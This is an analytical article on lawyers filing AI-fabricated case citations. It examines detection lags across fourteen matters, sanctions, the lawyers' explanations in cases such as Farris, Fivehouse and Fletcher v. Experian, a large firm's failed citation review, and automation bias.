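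Judges often say that candor would have helped, as Castel did in *Mata* and the Ninth Circuit did in *Lnu*. Feldman's review of 100 cases supports them, since it found milder outcomes after prompt admissions. He drew the cases from Charlotin's database and limited the main analysis to those with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough detail to judge how the lawyer responded. Nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame or repeated the misconduct. The public part of the review gives no percentages.

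That pattern fits the individual cases, but it does not prove that candor caused the lighter outcomes. Lawyers may find small errors easier to admit, and judges who have decided on a harsh sanction have reason to describe the lawyer's explanations harshly. However, the database omits cases that ended without a ruling because the lawyer admitted the error early, so the review may understate how much candor helps.

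The bigger problem for detection is that most of this leniency goes to lawyers who admit an error after someone else has found it. A lawyer can therefore wait for a warning, apologize at once and still receive most of the benefit. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a filed brief contains a fabrication and a 50 percent chance that someone else would catch it. If getting caught costs $10,000 and reporting it first costs $1,000, rechecking saves an average of $80, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. If the lawyer knows that a chatbot supplied the cases and that nobody opened them, the chance of a fabrication is much higher and the recheck is plainly worth it.

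The ethics rule has a similar gap. Fucile explains that a lawyer must not "knowingly" fail to correct a false statement of law made to a court. A lawyer who finds a fake case must report it, but one who never rechecks the filing may not know there is anything to correct. The Ninth Circuit narrowed that gap in *Lnu* by inferring knowledge partly from the lawyers' habit of filing briefs without reading the cases they cited. It also said that a proper correction immediately notifies the court and the other side, describes the error, and explains how it came about. Sethi had already filed a notice in another appeal that listed two invented citations simply as "errors", and the judges held that this was not enough.

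## How long does a fabrication stand before anyone notices?

Because filing lawyers rarely come forward first, an invented citation usually stands until an opponent or a judge looks it up. The measured delay depends on which dates a researcher compares. In *Flycatcher*, the New York trademark case, Joel MacMull, a co-defendant's lawyer, questioned the citations in Affable's brief by email two days after it was filed and told the court six days after filing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered a default judgment against Affable on February 5, 2026, 230 days after the filing.

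### Three intervals

The detection lag, from the filing to the first recorded doubt, was 2 of those 230 days. Another 4 days passed before the court received notice. The remaining 224 days ran from that notice to the ruling on the lawyer's misconduct.

The time from doubt to notice is often zero, because an opponent who raises a fabrication in a brief tells the court at the same moment. Warning the filer privately first usually adds a few days. An opponent who waits to tell the court until filing a sanctions motion adds at least 21 days, the waiting period under Rule 11. A judge who detects a fabrication may not tell the lawyers at once. In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com*, the court held back its order to show cause until it had seen the other side's brief. Recorded lags for courts are therefore probably somewhat longer than the time courts actually took to detect the fabrications.

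The date in a database of court decisions marks the end of the last interval, so subtracting the filing date from it gives the sum of all three. Ranking cases by that sum can misstate which citations were questioned sooner. In the Colorado defamation case *Coomer v. Lindell*, Judge Nina Wang ruled on the false citations 132 days after the filing, about three months sooner than the judge did in *Flycatcher*. But nobody questioned the *Coomer* brief on the record for 55 days, compared with 2 days in *Flycatcher*.

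Sometimes the listed decision follows an earlier one about the same brief. Charlotin's entry for *Mavy*, the Arizona Social Security case, is dated January 13, 2026, 231 days after the lawyer filed her brief. By then a magistrate judge had already imposed sanctions. The court later reversed them all, then reinstated two on other grounds. In other cases the decision date is close to the first doubt, because the judge first mentions the problem in the ruling itself. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, the Hennepin County District Court described the nonexistent cases in the same October 29 order that denied the motion relying on them. A database date alone doesn't show whether a court had already raised the problem.

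### How the court calendar sets the lag

An opponent normally responds in the next brief, so that brief's due date largely determines how soon a doubt can reach the record. That chance passed in *Coomer v. Lindell*, where the false citations were in the response to a motion in limine, which asks the judge to decide before trial what evidence the jury may hear. Eric Coomer's lawyers filed the motion on February 10, the defendants' lawyers responded on February 25, and Coomer's lawyers replied on March 7 (Wang, 2025). The next event for that motion was the pretrial conference, held on April 21 according to the show-cause order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (*Coomer v. Lindell*, 2025).

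Coomer's lawyers therefore had a scheduled opportunity to object on day 10 and the next on day 55. At the conference, Wang let both sides argue the motion before she asked about the citations. In her July ruling, she identified two more errors, a misquotation and a misdescribed case, that she had not raised at the conference. False citations in a single brief can thus have different detection lags.

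A court can rule on an emergency motion before the notice period for an ordinary hearing would have ended. Bankruptcy Rule 2002(q)(1), as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), requires at least 21 days' notice by mail of a hearing on whether to recognize a foreign insolvency proceeding. The firm's clients, the liquidators of the Prince Global companies, also wanted emergency relief before that hearing. Sullivan & Cromwell filed the emergency motion on April 9, and the partner in charge learned of its errors on April 16, after Boies Schiller had raised them. Glenn's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* granted a corrected version. Russ's *Prince Global Liquidators Get OK To Hunt US Bank Records* (2026) dates that ruling to April 22, 13 days after the original motion. If Boies Schiller had taken 21 days to notice the errors, its warning would have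 come eight days after the ruling.

Courts rule on minor requests even faster. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Butler Snow lawyers cited cases invented by ChatGPT. On May 12, 2025, they asked to exceed the page limit, and the court agreed 78 minutes later. That afternoon they filed the longer motion, which contained a false citation. The opponent did not contest the request for extra pages, so it had no brief to write. If the request had cited an invented case, the opponent would have had little time to notice.

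Judges may take months to decide an ordinary motion. MacMull's client filed a motion to dismiss on the same day as Affable's, and Judge Failla decided it 230 days later, on the day she entered the default judgment. If MacMull and the plaintiffs had missed the false citations, and Failla had looked them up only while preparing her ruling, the citations might have gone unnoticed for more than seven months. The federal Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 requires twice-yearly public reports of each judge's motions that have been pending for more than six months, but it does not require a decision by then.

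Appeals judges generally start reading closely later, usually after all the briefs are in. Rule 31 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives the responding side 30 days after service of the opening brief, and gives the appellant another 21 days to reply. Without extensions, the last brief can therefore arrive up to 51 days after the opening brief is served.

### Lags in fourteen matters

The table below covers fourteen matters in which lawyers filed false citations and the record shows, exactly or within a narrow range, when the citations were filed and when someone first doubted them. For each matter, it uses the earliest false filing with a usable date. The dates come mainly from judges' orders. Those for *Prince Global* come from Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, and those for Zachariah Crabill's case come from the disciplinary record and press reports.

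The table is not a random sample, because all its entries come from cases that earlier sections discuss for other reasons, and judges tend to set out a full chronology when the lawyers have made the problem worse. It contains no appeals. The last column shows whether the record includes a ruling on the false filing from before anyone questioned it.

| Matter | Filing date | First recorded doubt | Detector | Days | Ruling in between |
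|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flycatcher v. Affable* | June 20, 2025 | June 22, 2025 | Co-defendant | 2 | No |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* | January 22, 2026 | January 27, 2026 | Opponent | 5 | No |
| *Prince Global* | April 9, 2026 | By April 16, 2026 | Opponent | 7 at most | Unclear |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | May 7, 2025 | May 15, 2025 | Opponent | 8 | No |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | March 1, 2023 | March 15, 2023 | Opponent | 14 | No |
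| *Jackson Hospital* | July 29, 2025 | August 21, 2025 | Opponent | 23 | No |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy* | April 18, 2025 | June 17, 2025, or later | Opponent | 60 or more | No |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | April 14, 2025 | April 14, 2025 | Special master | 0 | No |
| *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com* | After October 20, 2025 | Before November 18, 2025 | Judge | Under 29 | No |
| *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* | May 22, 2025 | June 19, 2025 | Judge | 28 | No |
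| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | November 5, 2025 | December 10, 2025 | Judge | 35 | No |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | February 25, 2025 | April 21, 2025 | Judge | 55 | No |
| *Mavy v. Commissioner* | May 27, 2025 | June 12 to July 31, 2025 | Judge | 16 to 65 | No |
| Crabill's motion, Colorado | May 2023 | By May 5, 2023 | Filer | 4 at most | No |

For the seven matters that an opponent or co-defendant caught, the median lag is 8 days and the range is 2 to at least 60. For the six that a court caught, the median is between 22 and 32 days, because two of the lags are known only as ranges. The courts' lags run from the same day to 55 days, or to 65 if the judge in *Mavy* found the errors at the last possible moment. Crabill, the only filer to catch the problem, noticed within four days.

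Some rows required judgment calls. The *IBSpot.com* limit is based on a sworn statement, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, that the company and its lawyer learned of the default judgment on October 20, before the firm drafted its motion. In *Jackson Hospital*, the judge was also checking the citations himself and may have doubted them before the opponents filed their lists. The *Montes* figure is counted from the complaint, which cited an invented case in a footnote. Counting instead from the June 12 briefs, which the company's lawyers questioned after five days, would lower the opponents' median by at most three days.

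The gap between the medians for opponents and courts partly reflects the order in which they read. Judges usually read a filing after the opponent has had a turn, so most of the fabrications they are first to catch are ones the opponent has already missed. The gap does not mean that judges read more slowly. Michael Wilner, the special master in *Lacey*, found the first problems on the day the brief arrived.

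The last interval is usually the longest. Seven of the matters have a clear date for both the notice and the ruling on misconduct:

| Matter | Days from notice to ruling |
|---|---|
| *Lacey* | 21 |
| *Johnson* | 69 |
| *Coomer* | 77 |
| *Mata* | 99 |
| *Withers* | 180 |
| *Flycatcher* | 224 |
| *Montes* | 287 |

The median is 99 days. In *Lacey*, *Coomer* and *Withers*, where a court detected the fabrications, the count starts when the court told the lawyers. A fabrication that an opponent spots within a week may therefore enter a database months later.

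### Why the observed lags are too short

Collections of known cases leave out fabrications that nobody has found yet, which makes the average lag look shorter than it is, even if every known case has accurate dates. Statisticians call this right truncation. Suppose two lawyers each file an invented case in November 2026. An opponent catches one in December, and a court finds the other while preparing a ruling in August 2027. Anyone who measures lags at the end of 2026 will count only the first.

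Rapid growth in the number of fabrications makes the distortion worse. Suppose half of all fabrications are discovered after one month and half after twelve, for a true average of 6.5 months. Suppose also that lawyers filed 100 briefs with fabrications in one month a year ago and 400 last month. This month's discoveries then consist of 200 from last month's briefs and 50 from the briefs of a year ago. Late discoveries make up only 20 percent of this month's total instead of half, so the average lag for the month is 3.2 months, less than half the true average.

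In this example, if last month's total was *g* times the total a year ago, late catches make up 1/(1 + *g*) of the discoveries. With no growth, *g* is 1 and the share is the correct 50 percent. Vaquill AI's counts of American lawyer entries are counts of decisions, so they are only a rough guide to the growth in false filings. They rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, which would cut the late share in the example to 6 percent. The pace through October 12, 2026, suggests about 2.2 times as many entries in 2026 as in 2025, which would give 31 percent.

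As growth in the number of fabrications slows, older ones make up a larger share of new discoveries, so the average observed lag rises even if opponents and judges catch them as quickly as before. A researcher could mistake that rise for declining vigilance. Conversely, the short lags in the 2025 records may partly reflect how few fabrications from 2023 and 2024 there were to find.

Growth in false filings has little effect on lags of a few weeks. If false filings quadruple steadily every year, fabrications that take 28 days to find appear only about 7 percent less often, relative to those that take 8 days, than they would without growth. So growth explains little of the difference between opponents and courts in the table. It mainly hides long lags. At the same growth rate, fabrications that take six months to find appear about half as often as they should compared with immediate catches,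 and those that take two years appear a sixteenth as often.

Collections of decisions add a further delay, because they include a case only after a court has written about it. An opponent may have noticed false citations within a week in a brief from the summer of 2026, but the case may still be waiting for a ruling. The recent briefs in these collections are therefore mostly ones whose false citations were detected and ruled on quickly.

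Sampling filings instead of decisions would help here too, if the researcher followed every filing for the same length of time. For briefs filed in April 2025, a researcher could now count every recorded catch within 18 months and calculate what share came in the first week, the first month and so on. The count would still miss later catches, but growth since April 2025 would no longer affect the result.

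### What delay costs

Until someone objects, the other side has to answer arguments that rest on invented law, and the court may spend a hearing on them. In *Nuvola*, Judge Laurie Miller had to set a second hearing for November 7, nine days after her ruling, for one lawyer to explain the citations and the other to explain why he had missed them. In a passage of *Dec v. Mullin* quoted by Barago, the Seventh Circuit called the search for false citations and the questioning of lawyers "unnecessary work on a case within a case".

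Late discovery can also remove the quickest remedy. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal said the fabrications would have justified striking the opening brief or dismissing the appeal. But the respondents had already answered the brief's arguments, so the court decided the appeal on the merits. If the respondents had found the fabricated quotations before writing their answer, they could have asked the court to strike the brief and perhaps avoided much of the work.

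The lawyers in *Coomer* used the delay in their defense. They told Wang that lead counsel had been unaware of any problem in a response "filed 55 days earlier", and that they had filed the wrong draft by mistake. Wang had to compare file names, emails and several versions of the document before she rejected their account. She ordered one lawyer and his firm to pay $3,000 and the other lawyer to pay another $3,000, according to The Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2026).

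A lawyer whose fabrications go unnoticed can also keep making the same mistake. In *Johnson*, Matthew Reeves of Butler Snow added ChatGPT's citations to the motion filed on May 7, 2025, and to another filed on May 12. The prisoner's lawyers objected to both on May 15, eight days after the first filing. In *Montes*, the invented case in the complaint had stood for 55 days when the plaintiff's lawyers filed two briefs containing more invented cases. An early objection to the complaint might have made them check those briefs.

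In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, the Mississippi age discrimination case, a junior lawyer drafted at least ten filings that contained hallucinations, according to NYSBA. Her firm had restricted its use of AI after learning about one false memorandum, but she broke the new policy. The court disqualified her and two supervisors, and ordered them to send its decision to the judge in every pending case in which they appeared. The firm also had to carry out an internal audit.

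A client can be harmed even when a fabrication is found early. In *Lacey*, Wilner found the first errors within hours, but he still refused to order any of the discovery the client had sought in her dispute over State Farm's documents. He wrote in the order, published by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, that she was "clearly not at fault" but would bear the consequences.

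In both *Flycatcher* and *Prince Global*, another party's lawyers caught the errors within a week. In *Flycatcher*, Affable's lawyer kept filing false material after the warning. Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025) reports that he apologized for the last false citation, calling it a "clerical error". Affable still lost by default. In *Prince Global*, Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to the court two days after its partner learned of the errors, listed the corrections paragraph by paragraph, and filed a corrected motion. Its clients got their ruling four days later.

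## Why did the drafting lawyers' own review fail?

A lawyer who looks up every citation before filing will usually find an invented case before an opponent or a judge can. The lawyers in the recorded cases either skipped that step or did it in a way that could not expose the fabrication. Many have had to explain why to a court, and two news reviews from 2025 collect their explanations. For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, reporters searched court records from dozens of cases for the lawyers' formal explanations and apologies. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases for the technology site Ars Technica. Both reviews started from Charlotin's database, and some lawyers appear in both.

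Lawyers most often blamed their assistants, according to 404 Media. Belanger found that the most common excuse was not knowing that anyone had used AI to draft the filing, and lawyers who gave it usually blamed a subordinate. Neither source gives counts, and the excuses all come from lawyers facing punishment, who have good reason to plead haste or ignorance, which a judge may forgive, and to deny knowing that the citations were unreliable. Their explanations deserve more weight when something else in the record supports them, or when they make the lawyer look worse.

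### Six hours of editing in *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) contains one of the more believable explanations. John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug case in Kentucky and appealed a sentencing enhancement for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed the opening brief on October 21, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*.

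The judges first suspected AI because the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", included the name of Westlaw's AI assistant. They then found three quotations that were not in the sources Howe cited. He had also misrepresented two real cases. He cited *United States v. Washington* as a decision reversing an enhancement like Farris's, but the court had upheld the enhancement. He quoted *United States v. Anthony* on the lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor.

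On February 23, 2026, 125 days after the filing, the court ordered Howe to explain. He replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file, and he followed the same process for the reply brief. He said that his office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025 and that he was not familiar with it. He admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft.

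The file name supports Howe's account, and the account makes him look careless, so the judges had little reason to doubt it. The account also shows that a lawyer can spend a long time on a brief without checking its quotations. Editing can improve the argument and the prose, but it does not reveal invented quotations. To find those, Howe needed to open *Washington* and *Anthony*, both published decisions of the court he was writing to.

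The judges acknowledged the lawyer's candor but denied him any pay for the appeal and sent their opinion to the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk. They also removed him from the case and ordered new briefs from another lawyer, which further delayed a decision on Farris's sentence.

A South Carolina lawyer put fake cases from Microsoft's Copilot into a motion for an urgent court order without checking that any of them existed. 404 Media quoted him blaming "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology".

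### Tools that looked like legal databases

Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT in *Mata* because he believed it was a kind of search engine. By 2025 most lawyers had heard that ChatGPT invents cases, but some did not expect other products to do the same. Belanger describes a California lawyer who relied on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The lawyer said he had mistaken them for ordinary results.

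James Johnson, a court-appointed lawyer in Alabama, gave a more detailed version of this explanation. He was at an out-of-state hospital with a relative when he learned that the court had moved up a conference in his client's case. His state bar gave him access to Fastcase, a real case database, but he would have had to open it in a separate browser, and he found it "tedious to toggle back and forth" on a laptop. The plug-in Ghostwriter Legal was already in his Microsoft Word sidebar. He told the court that he knew ChatGPT was unreliable but had not expected the same problem from a legal tool.

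Judge Terry Moorer pointed out that Ghostwriter Legal's own information made clear that it used ChatGPT by default. He found Johnson's conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and fined him $5,000. Johnson's client dismissed him immediately. Johnson told Belanger that the court had made plainly wrong findings of fact and that the sanctions were on appeal.

Tools from established legal publishers can also make errors, as can those that large firms build for themselves. Pfefferkorn cites a study by several of her Stanford colleagues that found "disturbingly high levels of hallucinations" in AI research tools from Lexis and Westlaw. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned a lawyer at the injury firm Morgan & Morgan over motions that cited eight cases fabricated by the firm's in-house AI platform.

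Lawyers' claims about which tool misled them are not always reliable. A Louisiana lawyer told a court that she had mistakenly verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, which she described as an AI-assisted research tool, but she could not produce the research history when the judge asked for it. According to Belanger, the citations had come from a suspended lawyer who did the research for her, and she had only assumed that he used Westlaw. She eventually agreed that Westlaw had not generated them, and the judge ordered her to pay $1,000.

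Only 34 of the 114 US cases Pfefferkorn reviewed identified the tool used. ChatGPT, including products built on it, accounted for 18, Westlaw's tools for six and Lexis's for three. These counts are little help in judging which tool is safest, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each one. Some of the attributions may also be as unreliable as the Louisiana lawyer's first account.

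### Relying on whoever wrote the draft

Many of the lawyers in 404 Media's review had signed a draft that somebody else wrote. A Florida lawyer who took an appeal without pay hired a freelance paralegal because he lacked appellate experience. He read, finalized and filed the paralegal's brief without reviewing the authorities it cited. A Hawaii lawyer hired a New York attorney by the day, whom the lawyer described as "someone I had previously worked with and trusted". An Arizona lawyer who had relied on a hired brief writer described her as "experienced and credentialed".

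These lawyers relied on the drafter's experience instead of checking the citations, but a drafter who takes citations from a chatbot may know no more about them than the person who signs the filing. The local lawyers in *Withers* added a third signature but did not check the citations either.

A Texas lawyer read a response that a law clerk had drafted with AI, but he did not thoroughly examine the cases it cited. He told the court that his staff must now give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage highlighted, which requires somebody to open each case. The printout must come from a real database, because ChatGPT gave Schwartz excerpts of the invented opinions as well as their names. The Texas lawyer also banned his staff from using AI, but that rule is much harder to enforce because a finished draft may show no sign that AI was used.

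Blaming a subordinate is convenient, and judges can seldom test the claim without hearing from the subordinate. The Hawaii lawyer was not even sure that the New York attorney had used AI, according to a local news report that 404 Media cites. In a Texas case that Belanger describes, a lawyer revealed that his client, who was not a lawyer, had played a significant part in drafting the filing. He deflected blame for so long that the court put her on the stand.

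### When AI does the checking or the final edit

Some lawyers relied on another AI tool to check their filings. The lawyer in *Noland* asked ChatGPT to "enhance" his briefs, then ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, without reading them himself. A second chatbot that does not look up the cases can check only whether the text seems plausible, and invented citations usually do.

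AI can also introduce a fabrication after the lawyer has finished the research. An Oklahoma lawyer told a court that he had asked ChatGPT only to make his writing more persuasive and had not expected it to add citations. Michigan lawyers admitted missing incorrect text that AI had placed in the parentheses after five case citations. They said an internet failure shortly before a midnight deadline had disrupted their usual verification.

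If these accounts are accurate, a cite-check of an earlier draft would not have been enough, but comparing that draft with the final version would have shown any citation or quotation added during editing. The order of events is often uncertain, though. In one case from Washington, DC, a lawyer said he did not know that quotes had been added to his brief and blamed editing tools, including Grammarly and ProWritingAid. He also admitted inserting quotations and cases from Lexis's AI product without double-checking them, so the false material may have been there before he started editing.

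Lawyers can also bypass the check by reusing old text. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the lawyer thought she had probably copied the passage with the false authorities from an older brief. A lawyer who does this may assume that somebody checked the citations the first time. Each reuse can make the passage seem more reliable, even if nobody has ever looked up the cases.

### No time and no database

Many of the lawyers cited deadlines. An Indiana lawyer said he had only three days to file a brief, so he asked his paralegal to draft it and did not have time to review the draft carefully. An Iowa lawyer told an appeals court that she had used AI research tools because she could not log in to Westlaw. The court sympathized with the login trouble but sanctioned her, mainly because she had admitted the AI use only when ordered to explain her mistakes. It let her choose between a $150 fine and two hours of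 ethics training.

William Panichi, an Illinois family lawyer, said he used AI while he was "between research software". The court noted that he had "barely" done any personal work on the appeal, yet he defended charging a higher fee for it. It ordered him to give up the $6,925.62 he had received and pay another $1,000. Pfefferkorn found four cases in one 30-day period in which courts or opponents accused Panichi of misusing AI, so a temporary lack of software is at best part of the explanation.

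Lack of time is a better excuse for missing a false quotation than for missing a nonexistent case. In a dispute over fees, one sanctioned lawyer argued that typing a citation into Lexis or Westlaw takes 7.6 seconds. At that speed, typing in all 27 citations from the *Lacey* brief would take about three and a half minutes. Following up on those that didn't bring up a case would take longer, and reading the opinions to check what they hold could take hours. A lawyer with three days to write a brief should have time to look up every citation, even if there may not be time to read every opinion.

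Lack of database access also only partly explains the failure. CourtListener and Google Scholar are free, and Johnson had Fastcase through his bar association. Free databases may lack some genuine cases, but a failed search would still have shown these lawyers which citations needed attention.

*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, gives an unusually full account of a lawyer under time pressure. Rudy Renfer had spent 17 years in the US Attorney's Office and was defending the Defense Department in a lawsuit over medication coverage. He filed a brief containing false quotations and misstated holdings from real appeals court cases. The plaintiff pointed these out in his reply. For one statement, Renfer had cited pages 295 and 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

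Renfer first told the court in writing that he had made a clerical error by filing an unfinished draft. At a hearing on March 10, 2026, he read a statement under oath in which he took responsibility for unverified citations but did not mention AI. When the judge went through the errors one by one, Renfer testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, discovered this on December 22, 2025, "panicked", and used AI to catch up. He said he "could have sworn" that he had edited the result.

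The court did not accept that the false material was unintentional, since Renfer had chosen to use AI and had told his assistant to file the brief. It limited the sanction to a public reprimand because he had already lost his job. Renfer told the court he had decided to leave, but according to news reports cited in the order, the Justice Department fired him the day after the hearing.

Renfer's three explanations do not flatly contradict each other, since an AI-written draft that he forgot to verify could also be called an unfinished draft. But the fact that best explained the errors was missing from his first explanation and emerged only under detailed questioning at a hearing. Judges in many other cases never hold such a hearing, so the explanations on file there may also be incomplete.

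### *Fletcher v. Experian*

The Fifth Circuit tested a lawyer's explanation even more closely in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. A Texas district court had sanctioned the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm for suing two companies without a minimal investigation of the client's claims. His colleague Heather Hersh signed the reply brief in the appeal against those sanctions. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) recounts that the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations in the brief and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact. On December 18, 2025, about three months after the filing, the court ordered Hersh to explain how she had verified the brief.

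Hersh answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and that some paraphrased summaries had not matched the official text. She did not mention AI. The judges did not find her answer credible and sent her more questions. She then named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex as her sources.

The judges checked those sources themselves. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could contain a false quotation. The court read the CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw summaries of the cases in her brief and found none of the suspect quotations. The remaining sources were Casetext, now part of CoCounsel, and vLex, both of which the court identified as generative AI products.

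Hersh's explanation also could not account for two errors about the case itself, which no summary of an old decision could have caused. She wrote that nobody had ever served a formal Rule 11 motion, although one of the companies had served one at least 21 days before filing it. She also attributed an invented quotation to that company's brief.

When the court asked directly about AI, Hersh said that she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe this either, and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that she had taken no steps to verify it. But they accepted that she learned of the errors only from their order. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction than the $2,500 fine if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

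The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It received 13 comments, many of which called the rule unnecessary, and decided that existing duties were enough. Hersh's history suggests that a written assurance may not change what a lawyer does. In June 2025, a magistrate judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly. She then swore, as her firm's managing attorney, that the firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence and candor. She filed the false reply brief about three months later.

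### A firm with rules and a citation review

Most of the lawyers described so far worked alone or in small offices. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, had formal rules for AI, mandatory training and a separate process for reviewing citations, but its April 2026 motion in *Prince Global* still contained false material. The partner Andrew Dietderich described these safeguards in his letter of apology to the bankruptcy court.

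The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks completion. The training warns them about invented cases and inaccurate quotations and instructs them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's office manual requires lawyers to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program. Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" when the firm prepared the motion.

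The general citation review also failed, missing both the false citations from AI and other errors that seemed to be at least partly manual. The attached schedule lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion, including changes to quotations, page numbers and years. For *In re Soundview Elite*, the firm corrected the volume, page and year. The schedule does not show which errors came from AI, so a reader can't tell how many invented items the reviewers missed.

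The citation review failed even though the reviewers did not need to know about the AI use to catch the errors. Looking up every citation and quotation would have exposed the false ones, whoever had written them. Dietderich did not explain whether the reviewers skipped some citations, ran out of time on an emergency motion, or checked them all but missed the errors. He also did not identify the AI tool or the person who used it. His letter describes the firm's safeguards in much more detail than their failure.

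The firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found several clerical errors but none that it attributed to AI. That suggests the problem was confined to one document, but the conclusion rests on the firm's own review.

### Why most of the firms are small

Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices in her 114 cases. Solo lawyers accounted for 65 of them (50.4 percent) and firms with two to 25 lawyers for 51 (39.5 percent), together about 90 percent. Only 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers, and two were government offices.

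The count does not show whether a solo lawyer is more likely to file a fabricated citation than a lawyer at a large firm, because it leaves out the lawyers who filed accurate briefs. Suppose 900 lawyers from small firms and 100 from large ones each file one brief, and 1 percent of the briefs in each group contain a fabrication. Small firms will produce nine of the ten bad briefs, even though the risk is the same in both groups. If each group had 500 lawyers instead, the same split would mean that the risk at small firms was nine times as high.

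Apart from government offices, Pfefferkorn's sample has 116 small practices and 11 larger firms, or about 10.5 to 1. If small practices file 10.5 times as many briefs as larger firms, both groups have the same number of incidents per brief. If small practices file only five times as many, their rate is about twice as high. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American profession, but she does not say how many briefs each group files.

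She also counts a firm with more than 1,000 lawyers once per incident, just like a solo lawyer, which complicates the comparison because the firm has many more lawyers who could cause an incident. She had to guess from names such as "Law Office of Jane Smith" that some lawyers worked alone. The sample includes only incidents that reached a court order, so if large firms settle more of these problems privately with opponents, it makes them look safer than they are.

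There are still good reasons to think small practices face a higher risk. A solo lawyer may have no colleague to review a draft or librarian to check the citations, and is more likely to lack a full legal database. All five lawyers who appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases worked alone or in small firms. She also points to the workload and personal problems in 404 Media's accounts, which are harder to cope with in a small office. But her figures cannot show how large any difference in risk is.

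### Automation bias and verification drift

Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025), in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, name two psychological reasons people may file AI output unchecked. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking a person would otherwise do. The other is what Alimardani calls "verification drift". He explains in *The siren's song of GenAI*, an LSJ article for Australian lawyers, that people may start out aware that AI makes things up, then become overconfident as they work with its polished text and come to see checking as less necessary.

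The idea came from a study of Alimardani's law students at the University of Wollongong. They were allowed to use AI for an assignment on self-driving vehicles and received guidance, practical exercises and feedback on verifying its output. Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 agreed to let him include their work. Completely invented sources were rare, but several students attributed false or misleading claims to real ones. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared robotic taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

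*Borderline disaster*, the peer-reviewed article on the study, reports that a "notable portion" of students included fabricated or inaccurate AI material despite the instruction. The study is small, the students chose whether to take part, and neither account describes a comparison group without training, so the study can't show how much the training helped. It also did not observe students' caution fading as they worked, and Alimardani offers drift only as "one possible explanation". His experience as a marker may be equally relevant, because he overlooked several plausible inaccuracies at first and found them only when he spent several hours per assignment comparing claims with sources.

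Automation bias fits some of the court cases well. Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese*, could not find it, and still assumed that ChatGPT had found a real case. A lawyer who got the same citation from a stranger would probably have been more suspicious. The bias does not explain the mistake of the Texas lawyer whose clerk used AI without his knowledge, because he was trusting a person.

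Verification drift is harder to identify because it requires evidence that the lawyer was cautious at first. Howe described himself as unfamiliar with CoCounsel and reported no early period of careful checking. Renfer said he had meant to verify the text, but his testimony suggests forgetfulness more than growing trust in the tool. The Washington, DC, lawyer's account fits drift better. He had used Lexis's AI product since the previous summer, had "never had a problem", and disregarded its warning to check citations. He did not say whether he had checked them more carefully at first.

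Drift is also possible at Sullivan & Cromwell, since the firm's training had warned every lawyer with access to AI about false citations. But the lawyers could have ignored the training from the first day, and Dietderich's letter does not rule that out. Drift is a sympathetic explanation for lawyers facing sanctions to give, because it presents a failure to check as a common mental lapse. Judges have no practical way to tell drift from a decision to save time.

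Experiments outside law support the broader claim that people defer too readily to AI. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes several. In one, participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, then received random feedback from a robot. Their first answers were mostly accurate, but they usually changed them when the robot disagreed. In another, researchers at the Wharton School gave participants feedback on each item and paid them for correct answers. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it.

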